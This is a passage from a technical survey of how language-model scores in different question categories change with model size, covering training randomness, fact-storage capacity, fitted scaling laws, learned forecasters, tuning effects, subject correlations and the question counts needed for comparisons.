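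*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chance in training accounts for many of the remaining jumps. The researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, using 80 random starting points, and retrained it on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The runs fell into two groups, one scoring near 0% because the models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scoring 25% or more. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. With 1.5 billion parameters, the runs consistently scored around chance level or higher.

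On this account, larger models are more likely to learn a skill, and that likelihood can rise gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model per size, so they may see a jump at whatever size a run happens to succeed. The MMLU experiment used small, partly retrained models and mainly concerned the answer format, so it does not show that full-scale training runs also split into those that learn a skill and those that don't.

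Average accuracy can also fall because fewer training runs succeed. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 10%. If the share of successful runs drops from 50% to 30% while their score rises to 92%, the average falls from 50% to about 35%. Zhao and colleagues found ranges of scale like this on a counting task, where average accuracy fell but successful runs did not get worse. On a grammar task, three-layer networks scored around 70%, while six-layer networks mostly scored 100% but sometimes 0%. Anyone who trained one network of each size could see a gain of about 30 points or a loss of about 70.

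When a test compares the probabilities of two answers, its scoring rule can also produce a decline even as the right answer becomes more likely. For example, if a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% but that of a wrong answer from 8% to 25%, it fails a question that the smaller model passed. This could have happened in the NND tests of 2022, but nobody has checked. Exact match cannot cause a decline in this way, because pᵐ rises whenever p does.

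### How many facts a parameter can hold

A limit on how much a model can store might explain why recall of facts keeps improving at sizes where answering from a supplied text has levelled off. Neither steps nor scoring rules explain this. Storage is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, because it could be any of roughly 500 years and 2⁹ is 512.

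In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information models store by training them on made-up biographies. (Yuanzhi Li is not the author of the test of obscure facts.) Because every detail was chosen at random, they could calculate exactly how much information the text contained. A birth date takes 16.0 bits, a birth city 7.6, a university 8.2, a field of study 6.6, an employer 8.0 and a pronoun 1. Excluding names, the total is about 47.6 bits per person, which *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also gives.

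If each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of all sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1 billion parameters can store about 42 million of these biographies, and one with 10 billion can store about 420 million.

Other methods give similar figures. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter from hundreds of GPT-style models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model. It reports 2.00 bits per parameter for one adapter, though this may be an underestimate.

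Skills based on rules have different storage needs from facts. Memorizing the sum of every pair of four-digit numbers would mean storing 81 million answers of about 14 bits each, which would take over 570 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Adding digit by digit requires only the results for 200 combinations (two digits, with or without a carry), which take up less than 1,000 bits. A network needs more parameters to apply the rule in the right order, but how many it needs does not depend on the number of sums. Once a model has learned the rule, extra parameters help little, whereas there are always more facts to store.

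In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyzed a simple mathematical version of this contrast. Most training examples follow a hidden rule, while the rest have random labels that the model can only memorize. The model has to apply the rule to new examples and recall the random labels. They found that spare capacity makes it possible to do both, but that regularization, a penalty on large weights, could improve use of the rule while worsening recall. Training settings might therefore shift performance from one category to another without any change in model size. Their theory covers much simpler learners than language models, and in an image experiment deeper networks greatly reduced the conflict between applying the rule and recalling the labels.

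The storage explanation fits much of the evidence on language models. It would explain why knowledge questions need so much capacity, why grammar performance levels off early, and why pruning damages recall before it damages the ability to use a supplied passage. It also fits the finding that recall depends on total rather than active parameters. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts, storage per parameter fell by a factor of only 1.3, although the models used 8.8% of their parameters at a time.

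It also implies that better training should help small models catch up on rules more than on facts. Li checked this with developers' published scores for open models, estimating how much each score rose per month at a fixed model size:

| Test | Number of models | R² of score against log N | Gain at fixed size, points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 10 | 0.904 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.705 | 0.58 |
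| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.689 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.520 | 1.99 |

The SimpleQA result rests on only ten models, but Li's own test gives the same result with 100. An independent check, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), identified about 9% of the questions in the first version of Li's test as ambiguous or wrong, and found a scoring step that contradicted Li's paper. Correcting both problems cut the estimated sizes of the top closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, but every reanalysis still showed no improvement over time. Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and later revised the test.

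Storage space cannot be the whole explanation, however. At 2 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has room for 54 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits. Yet Gemma 3 lacked 23% of the Wikipedia facts tested in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*.

One likely reason is that most facts appear in training far fewer than 1,000 times. In the biography experiments, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text was also junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, as a web address might do in real data, reduced that loss to a factor of 2. So how often a fact appears and what surrounds it can matter as much as the number of parameters.

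If a small model recalled rare facts as well as a much larger one without looking anything up, that would be evidence against the storage explanation. DeepSeek-V4 Flash comes close, since it matched the recall of a predecessor more than twice its size. But the storage limit could still hold if the older model used its parameters inefficiently.

Limited storage also doesn't explain why performance in a category would decline as models grow, since extra room wouldn't make a model lose abilities it already had. A decline requires another assumption, such as the two-skill split for negated questions, in which knowing the original answer better leads the model to the wrong choice.

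### From mechanisms to question categories

To forecast a category's curve from the quantization model, we would need to know which units its questions require and how those units rank. No such list exists for common sense or science. Michaud and colleagues tried to find the units automatically by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters most affected their prediction. One group involved continuing a numbered sequence, a much narrower skill than any usual test category covers. The researchers suggest that one could forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help predict the training text, but a test's labels do not show that frequency.

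The scoring explanation can be used to convert accuracy per token into an exact-match score, but this requires a forecast of accuracy per token. The storage explanation separates facts from rules, but human-labeled question categories often combine them. "Entity" questions, for instance, include both counting the coins in a cup and recalling where someone was born.

Models can do much better on some questions than on others that ask for the same kind of fact. Li compared how often models knew the founding years of various institutions and places with how often they would be expected to, given the number of Wikipedia language editions that covered each one. Models knew the years for academic journals about 20 points more often than expected, and those for towns and other places 31 points less often. Li suggests that citations keep repeating information about journals, while a town's founding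 year may appear only in the history section of its own page. Li gave this explanation after the models had answered, and none of the three theories would have predicted from the category labels that towns would be harder than journals.

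## Forecasts from small models and comparisons across many models

Category labels don't show in advance how scores will change with model size, so forecasters test small models, fit a curve to the scores and extend it to larger models. Two papers from 2025 report results that seem to conflict on how well this works. In one, scores closely followed a simple curve on fewer than half of the tests examined. In the other, predictions of larger models' scores on twelve tests had an average error of about 2 points.

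### Tests that follow a simple curve, and tests that don't

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed results that another team had published in 2024 for 46 tests. They plotted each score against validation loss, the loss on text held back from training, instead of against parameter count. A test counted as predictable if its scores stayed close to the curve

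score = a × exp(c × L) + b

where L is the validation loss and a, b and c are numbers fitted to that test. They call this a linear law, because the points fall on a straight line once exp(c × L) replaces L on the horizontal axis.

Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%, fit the curve closely. The researchers sorted the other 28 into five groups, in which the score fell as loss improved (inverse scaling), changed direction, improved with a lot of scatter, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising along an S-shaped curve. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another team might sort the borderline tests differently.

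Scores also improve with model size in the scattered and S-shaped groups, so the 39% is not the share of tests on which bigger models do better. In those two groups, though, a forecaster cannot safely extrapolate from the scores. Someone choosing a model size therefore has reason to plot the scores for the relevant category before relying on a forecast based on them.

Changes in the set-up could also reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixed collection that includes code. When they measured validation loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss on CoQA, the test made of conversations. When they measured the same models' loss on a set of 100 programming languages, the C4 models did better, although the CoQA answers had not changed.

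The likely reason is that training on RedPajama improves a model's predictions of code without helping it much with conversations. If a C4 model and a RedPajama model predict code equally well, the C4 model is probably stronger in other respects. Validation loss is a fair way to compare models trained on the same text, but it can mislead when the training text differs.

The researchers also compared ten tests that two teams had both used. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one team's results and followed a clean curve in the other's, but the teams had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. The yes/no reading test BoolQ showed a trend for one team and none for the other, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal it. The researchers left Social IQa out of their analysis because one widely used version had a faulty answer key.

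### Forecasting scores directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, make the more optimistic case. They trained 130 models at Apple, with up to 17.6 billion parameters, on text that was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. Their main forecasts cover models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and skip validation loss altogether:

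−log Q = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are positive numbers fitted to each test. Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance level is 0 and a perfect score is 1. On a four-option test, 25% correct becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 0.5.

Suppose α is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in compute then halves −log Q, which means taking the square root of Q. If a model starts at Q = 0.05, the next three models, each using ten times the compute of the one before, will reach about 0.22, 0.47 and 0.69. On a four-option test, these four values correspond to accuracies of 29%, 42%, 60% and 77%. The gains are 13, 19 and 16 points, so a smooth formula produces an S-shaped curve in accuracy.

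The formula cannot describe a decline, since Q always rises with C when A and α are positive. It is also of little use for models near chance, because the researchers left out scores less than 5 points above chance when they fitted it, as those scores were too noisy.

To test the formula, they fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. They compared it with a more flexible formula that allows a bend in the curve.

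| Test | Kind of question | Average error in points, simple formula | Average error in points, formula with a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | School science | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| PIQA | Common sense | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| WebQuestions | Fact recall | 1.7 | 0.3 |
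| TriviaQA | Fact recall | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | Code | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP | Code | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Each formula had the smaller error on six tests, and a test's category did not reliably predict which formula would be better. For example, WebQuestions and TriviaQA both test fact recall, but the formula with a bend was more accurate on one and the simple formula was more accurate on the other.

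These extrapolations are short in terms of model size. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so 6.7 times the compute means only about 2.6 times the parameters. The largest model used in fitting had about 7 billion parameters. Someone with a 7-billion-parameter model could reasonably use this method to estimate the score of a 15-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe, but the results don't show that it would work for a 700-billion-parameter model.

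Krajewski and colleagues also tried the common two-step method, which predicts loss and then converts it to a test score, as Xiao and colleagues' forecasts did. Its average error was 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the conversion, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. The published errors for individual tests imply that these averages cover five multiple-choice tests. Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors in the first step carry over into the second and grow.

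A close fit is weak evidence of a good forecast. In the same comparison, the formula with a bend fitted the smaller models better than the simple one did (R² of 0.993 against 0.986), but its average error on the larger models was higher, at 2.0 points against 1.5.

The average score over several tests was easier to predict than the scores on individual tests. The researchers' forecast of the average rescaled score on ten of the tests was off by 1.2 points, while their forecasts for the ten separate tests were off by an average of about 2.2 points on the same scale. Some forecasts were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out in the average. An accurate forecast of an overall score therefore does not guarantee an accurate forecast for any one category in it.

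### Why the two papers can both be right

The twelve tests are popular, and models of this size make measurable progress on them. They don't include any standard reading-comprehension set such as SQuAD, or the three tests whose trends changed with the set-up in the other paper (CoQA, CommonsenseQA and BoolQ). The low errors therefore don't show whether forecasts would work for the comprehension questions on which performance stalled in the 2022 result.

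Krajewski and colleagues also kept the recipe almost constant, whereas Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on different texts and by different teams. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance level, while scores on eight other tests rose more than 10 points above chance and followed the same kind of curve as before. Scores in a category can thus go from improving predictably to not improving at all because the training text no longer covers that category, even over the same range of model sizes.

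The researchers acknowledge that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test, and that scores on mixed tests may look step-like or change direction. They give average errors but no uncertainty range for individual forecasts. They also tested only ordinary models without later training, so their results may not apply to mixture-of-experts models or models trained to reason.

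### What the fitted formula implies about size alone

Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a formula that separates model size from the amount of training text:

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

The formula resembles Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, but it has no constant term because a model could in principle answer every question correctly. Its average error was 1.8 points on models left out of the fit, including some trained on as many as 160 tokens per parameter.

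The table shows what extra parameters alone would add in each category, calculated from the published coefficients with the training text held at 300 billion tokens. The middle column of figures lies roughly within the range of the experiments, and the last is an extrapolation.

| Test | Kind of question | Gain from 1.7 to 17 billion parameters | Gain from 17 to 170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 40 points | 11 points |
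| TriviaQA | Fact recall | 22 | 12 |
| WebQuestions | Fact recall | 13 | 10 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 18 | 10 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 13 | 7 |
| SciQ | School science | 7 | 2 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 15 | 4 |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | 13 | 7 |
| PIQA | Common sense | 6 | 2 |

The benefit of model size varies widely between tests, even within one category. Scores on all nine tests rise smoothly by construction, but a tenfold increase in parameters adds 40 points on one test and 6 on another. HellaSwag gains more than WebQuestions over the smaller size range but less than half as much over the larger one.

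In the formula, part of each model's remaining shortfall comes from a lack of training text, which extra parameters can't fix. For PIQA at 17 billion parameters, the text term is more than three times as large as the parameter term, so extra training text would improve the score more than a larger model would. For TriviaQA the two terms are about equal, so extra parameters would still help considerably.

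Estimates of the maximum achievable score are less reliable. The researchers also tried a version of their compute formula that let each test have a maximum below 100%, to allow for ambiguous or wrongly labeled questions. This cut the forecast error from 3.0 points to 0.8 on HellaSwag and from 1.5 to 0.2 on PIQA. But it also put the maximum at 51% for WebQuestions and 78% for WinoGrande, which the researchers consider unlikely to be right. Their models were still far from a perfect score on both tests, so the data gave little indication of where scores would level off.

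### How closely each subject tracks the MMLU total

MMLU is not one of the twelve forecast tests, but an appendix to the same paper gives an R² for nearly every MMLU subject. Krajewski and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's accuracy on MMLU as a whole from its accuracy in one subject, so these R² values don't measure how well one can forecast each subject from compute. The values differ greatly between subjects. The table below gives some of them next to the number of questions each subject has in the public test set.

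| Subject | Questions | R² for predicting the overall MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| High school psychology | 545 | 0.99 |
| US foreign policy | 100 | 0.97 |
| Computer security | 100 | 0.97 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.52 |
| College chemistry | 100 | 0.40 |
| Global facts | 100 | 0.24 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 0.00 |

The models' overall scores had a standard deviation of about 9.8 points. The researchers report a typical error of 1.2 points when predicting a model's overall score from its psychology score, compared with 8.5 points when predicting it from its global facts score.

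The number of questions explains little of this. Five of the subjects in the table have 100 questions each, and their R² values run from 0.24 to 0.97. Subjects with fewer questions have noisier scores, but the effect of that noise on R² depends on how much the models really differ.

Suppose two subjects have 100 questions each, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 points affects every model's score in both. The models' true accuracy is spread evenly between 25% and 75% in the first subject and between 25% and 35% in the second. Even if true accuracy in both subjects followed the overall score perfectly, R² would be about 0.96 in the first and 0.48 in the second.

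Scores close to chance are therefore a plausible explanation for most of the low R² values. Besides abstract algebra and college chemistry, the subjects with an R² below 0.6 include college physics, econometrics, formal logic and machine learning, all hard for small models. This remains a guess because the paper does not discuss the cause or list accuracy by subject, but it would be easy to check with the evaluation results the researchers released.

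Neither explanation fits professional law. It is the largest subject in MMLU, so its score should have less noise than any other. A real relationship would also rarely produce an R² of 0.0000. The listed error equals the standard deviation of the overall scores, as it would for a flat line. The curve-fitting program probably failed on this subject.

Among models like these, the overall MMLU score predicts a model's psychology score well but its algebra score poorly. Anyone choosing a model for algebra should therefore look at algebra results, preferably from a test with more than MMLU's 100 algebra questions.

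### Learning the curves from earlier training runs

Forecasters can train a neural network to predict how scores will develop instead of choosing a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* with NeuNeu, a small network of 19.5 million parameters. They trained it on 144 published training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks.

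The network uses a model's scores from the first 20% of a training run to predict its scores for the other 80%. It also uses the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens of ordinary text. An average loss would hide differences between these tokens, for example if a model got much better at predicting names but slightly worse at predicting punctuation.

Across the 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which convert loss into accuracy with a separate S-shaped curve for each task. The logistic laws had an advantage because the researchers gave them the true average loss at each later point in training. The next table shows the errors for some tasks. The "average guess" column gives the error from always predicting the task's average score in the earlier runs.

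| Test | Average guess | Logistic law | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 points | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

A small error is less impressive when all models score about the same. On MMLU, the logistic law's error of 3.6 points was only slightly smaller than the average guess's error. BoolQ was the hardest of these tests for NeuNeu, whose error was only a quarter lower than the average guess's, compared with more than nine tenths lower on HellaSwag. BoolQ is also the only standard reading-comprehension set in the table, but a changing preference for "yes" or "no" could affect its score, as in the Modus Tollens task.

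Most of the improvement over logistic laws came from using the early scores. A version of the network without loss information achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. Individual token probabilities provided the rest, and average loss added nothing.

NeuNeu also worked on model families it was not trained on, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. When Hu and colleagues left 13 tasks out of its training, it still had lower error on them than logistic laws fitted directly to those tasks. It also gives a range with each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

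However, NeuNeu needs the first fifth of a large model's own training run, so it does not predict the large model's scores from a small model's. It is most useful to a developer who has started training several models and must decide which to continue. Given two partly trained models, NeuNeu correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws.

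### Badly tuned small models

Any forecast from small models assumes that those models are as good as their size allows. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how much such forecasts depend on tuning, the search for good training settings such as the size of each correction to the weights. They fitted training-loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the curves on models with up to 268 million.

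The amount of tuning mattered more than any other factor tested. With 4 combinations of settings tried at each size, the results showed no regular curve. With 16, the curve was still too noisy to estimate. It became clear with 64, but was accurate only with 256. How parameters were counted made little difference.

Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. Among randomly chosen combinations of settings, 7.9% brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best possible loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model.

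Uneven tuning could distort how size appears to affect scores in a question category. If a developer uses one set of untuned settings for a whole family, the smallest models will probably fall furthest short of their potential. Scores will then rise too steeply with size, because part of the rise comes from larger models being less sensitive to poor settings. Uneven tuning could also produce a dip at one size that is unrelated to the questions.

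Long extrapolations are risky even with good tuning. The researchers estimated the same curve several times, each time from a separate set of 128 runs per model size. The estimates agreed near the trained sizes but diverged beyond them. In a comparison of two versions of the transformer, the long-range forecast depended on what was assumed about the lowest possible loss. If it was the same for both versions, one was forecast to stay ahead at every size. If it differed between them, the other was forecast to overtake it eventually.

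These experiments concern loss, and the researchers still consider forecasts of scores on single tasks unreliable. They argue that developers often don't need such forecasts. When the training text stays the same, models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, so a design that lowers the loss should also improve test results. Developers can use this reasoning to choose between designs, but they can't use it to predict how many points a larger model will gain on science questions. It also fails when the training text changes, which is when the balance between categories is most likely to shift.

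### Correlations between subjects across thousands of models

Researchers can also study categories without training any models, by comparing published scores. An October 2026 analysis of 4,272 models found that the correlations between scores in pairs of MMLU subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. Models that do well in one subject therefore usually do well in the others.

Scores in two subjects can be highly correlated across models even when one subject improves much faster with size. For example, if four models of increasing size score 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% in history and 30%, 33%, 36% and 39% in algebra, the correlation is a perfect 1, although history improves more than three times as fast. High correlations are therefore compatible with the very different topic slopes in Rotaru's five Romanian models.

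High correlations can even coexist with a decline in every family. The next example has three invented families from different years, each with a small and a large model:

| Family | Model | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Small | 30% | 32% |
| Oldest | Large | 35% | 30% |
| Middle | Small | 50% | 52% |
| Middle | Large | 55% | 50% |
| Newest | Small | 70% | 72% |
| Newest | Large | 75% | 70% |

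In each family, the larger model does better in subject A and worse in subject B. But across all six models, the correlation between scores in the two subjects is 0.98, because newer families are much better at both. Differences between families can hide the effect of size within a family.

Even a correlation of 0.916 (an R² of 0.84) leaves a lot of uncertainty about a single model's score. If scores in a subject have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, a linear prediction of one subject from another would typically be off by about 6 points. At the lowest correlation, 0.489, the error would be about 13 points, hardly better than guessing the average. At the highest, 0.991, it would be about 2 points.

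Correlations between subject scores also depend on the range of models compared. A collection that runs from very weak to very strong models will produce high correlations almost automatically. Someone choosing between two good models is comparing across a much narrower range, where each model's specific strengths matter more. This would help explain why pairs of models in the BenchHub comparison often changed order from one category to another, even though subject scores are highly correlated overall.

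### Latent-skill models

High correlations suggest that a few underlying abilities could account for most scores. A latent-skill model makes this idea precise by using the pattern of scores to infer latent skills, meaning skills that nobody measures directly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a scaling law of this kind in 2024, and Lourie and colleagues list it among the alternatives to predicting scores from size or compute alone.

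In the simplest version, each model m has one general skill, θₘ, and its score in category k is

score = σ(bₖ + λₖ θₘ)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Smith and colleagues' formula. The number bₖ says how easy the category is, and λₖ, called the loading, says how strongly the category depends on the skill. The model then connects skill to size or compute within a family f:

θₘ = u_f + v_f log C

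A family with a better recipe has a higher starting point u_f or a steeper rise v_f. The loadings are the same for every family.

Suppose θ rises from −1 to 1 as compute grows, and bₖ is 0 in two categories. The score rises from 27% to 73% in the category with a loading of 1, and from 43% to 57% in the category with a loading of 0.3. The same improvement in skill adds 46 points in one category and 15 in the other, even though either score exactly determines the other.

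A single skill can explain a decline only if it has a negative loading. Otherwise, the explanation requires a second skill that lowers the score. Memo Trap, which asks for a familiar saying with an altered ending, is a natural example. Larger models are better at following instructions, which should raise the score, but they also remember the familiar ending better, which should lower it. Whether the score rises or falls depends on how fast each skill grows and how heavily it counts.

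If dozens of models have published results in a new category, someone choosing a model size can use those results to estimate the category's loading, or how strongly it depends on the general skill. They can then use a new model's scores on other tests to predict its score in that category. The method needs no parameter count, so it also works for closed models. But it predicts the effect of size only if the general skill rises predictably with size in that model family, and it assumes that loadings estimated from past models still hold. For example, a family trained on unusually little code could have a high general skill and still do badly on code.

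### Forecasting or testing

Forecasts matter most to developers who have not yet trained the larger model. Someone choosing between released models can test them directly on the relevant kind of question, and the main problem is having enough questions. Suppose two models each answer about 70% correctly and their question-by-question results have a correlation of 0.5. By Miller's formula for paired comparisons, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 9 points on the difference in their accuracy. A 5-point margin takes about 320 questions, and a 3-point margin about 900.

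Many published category scores are based on far fewer questions than that. If a larger model leads a smaller one by 4 points on a 100-question MMLU subject, there is little evidence that the larger model is better at that subject, whatever their overall scores.
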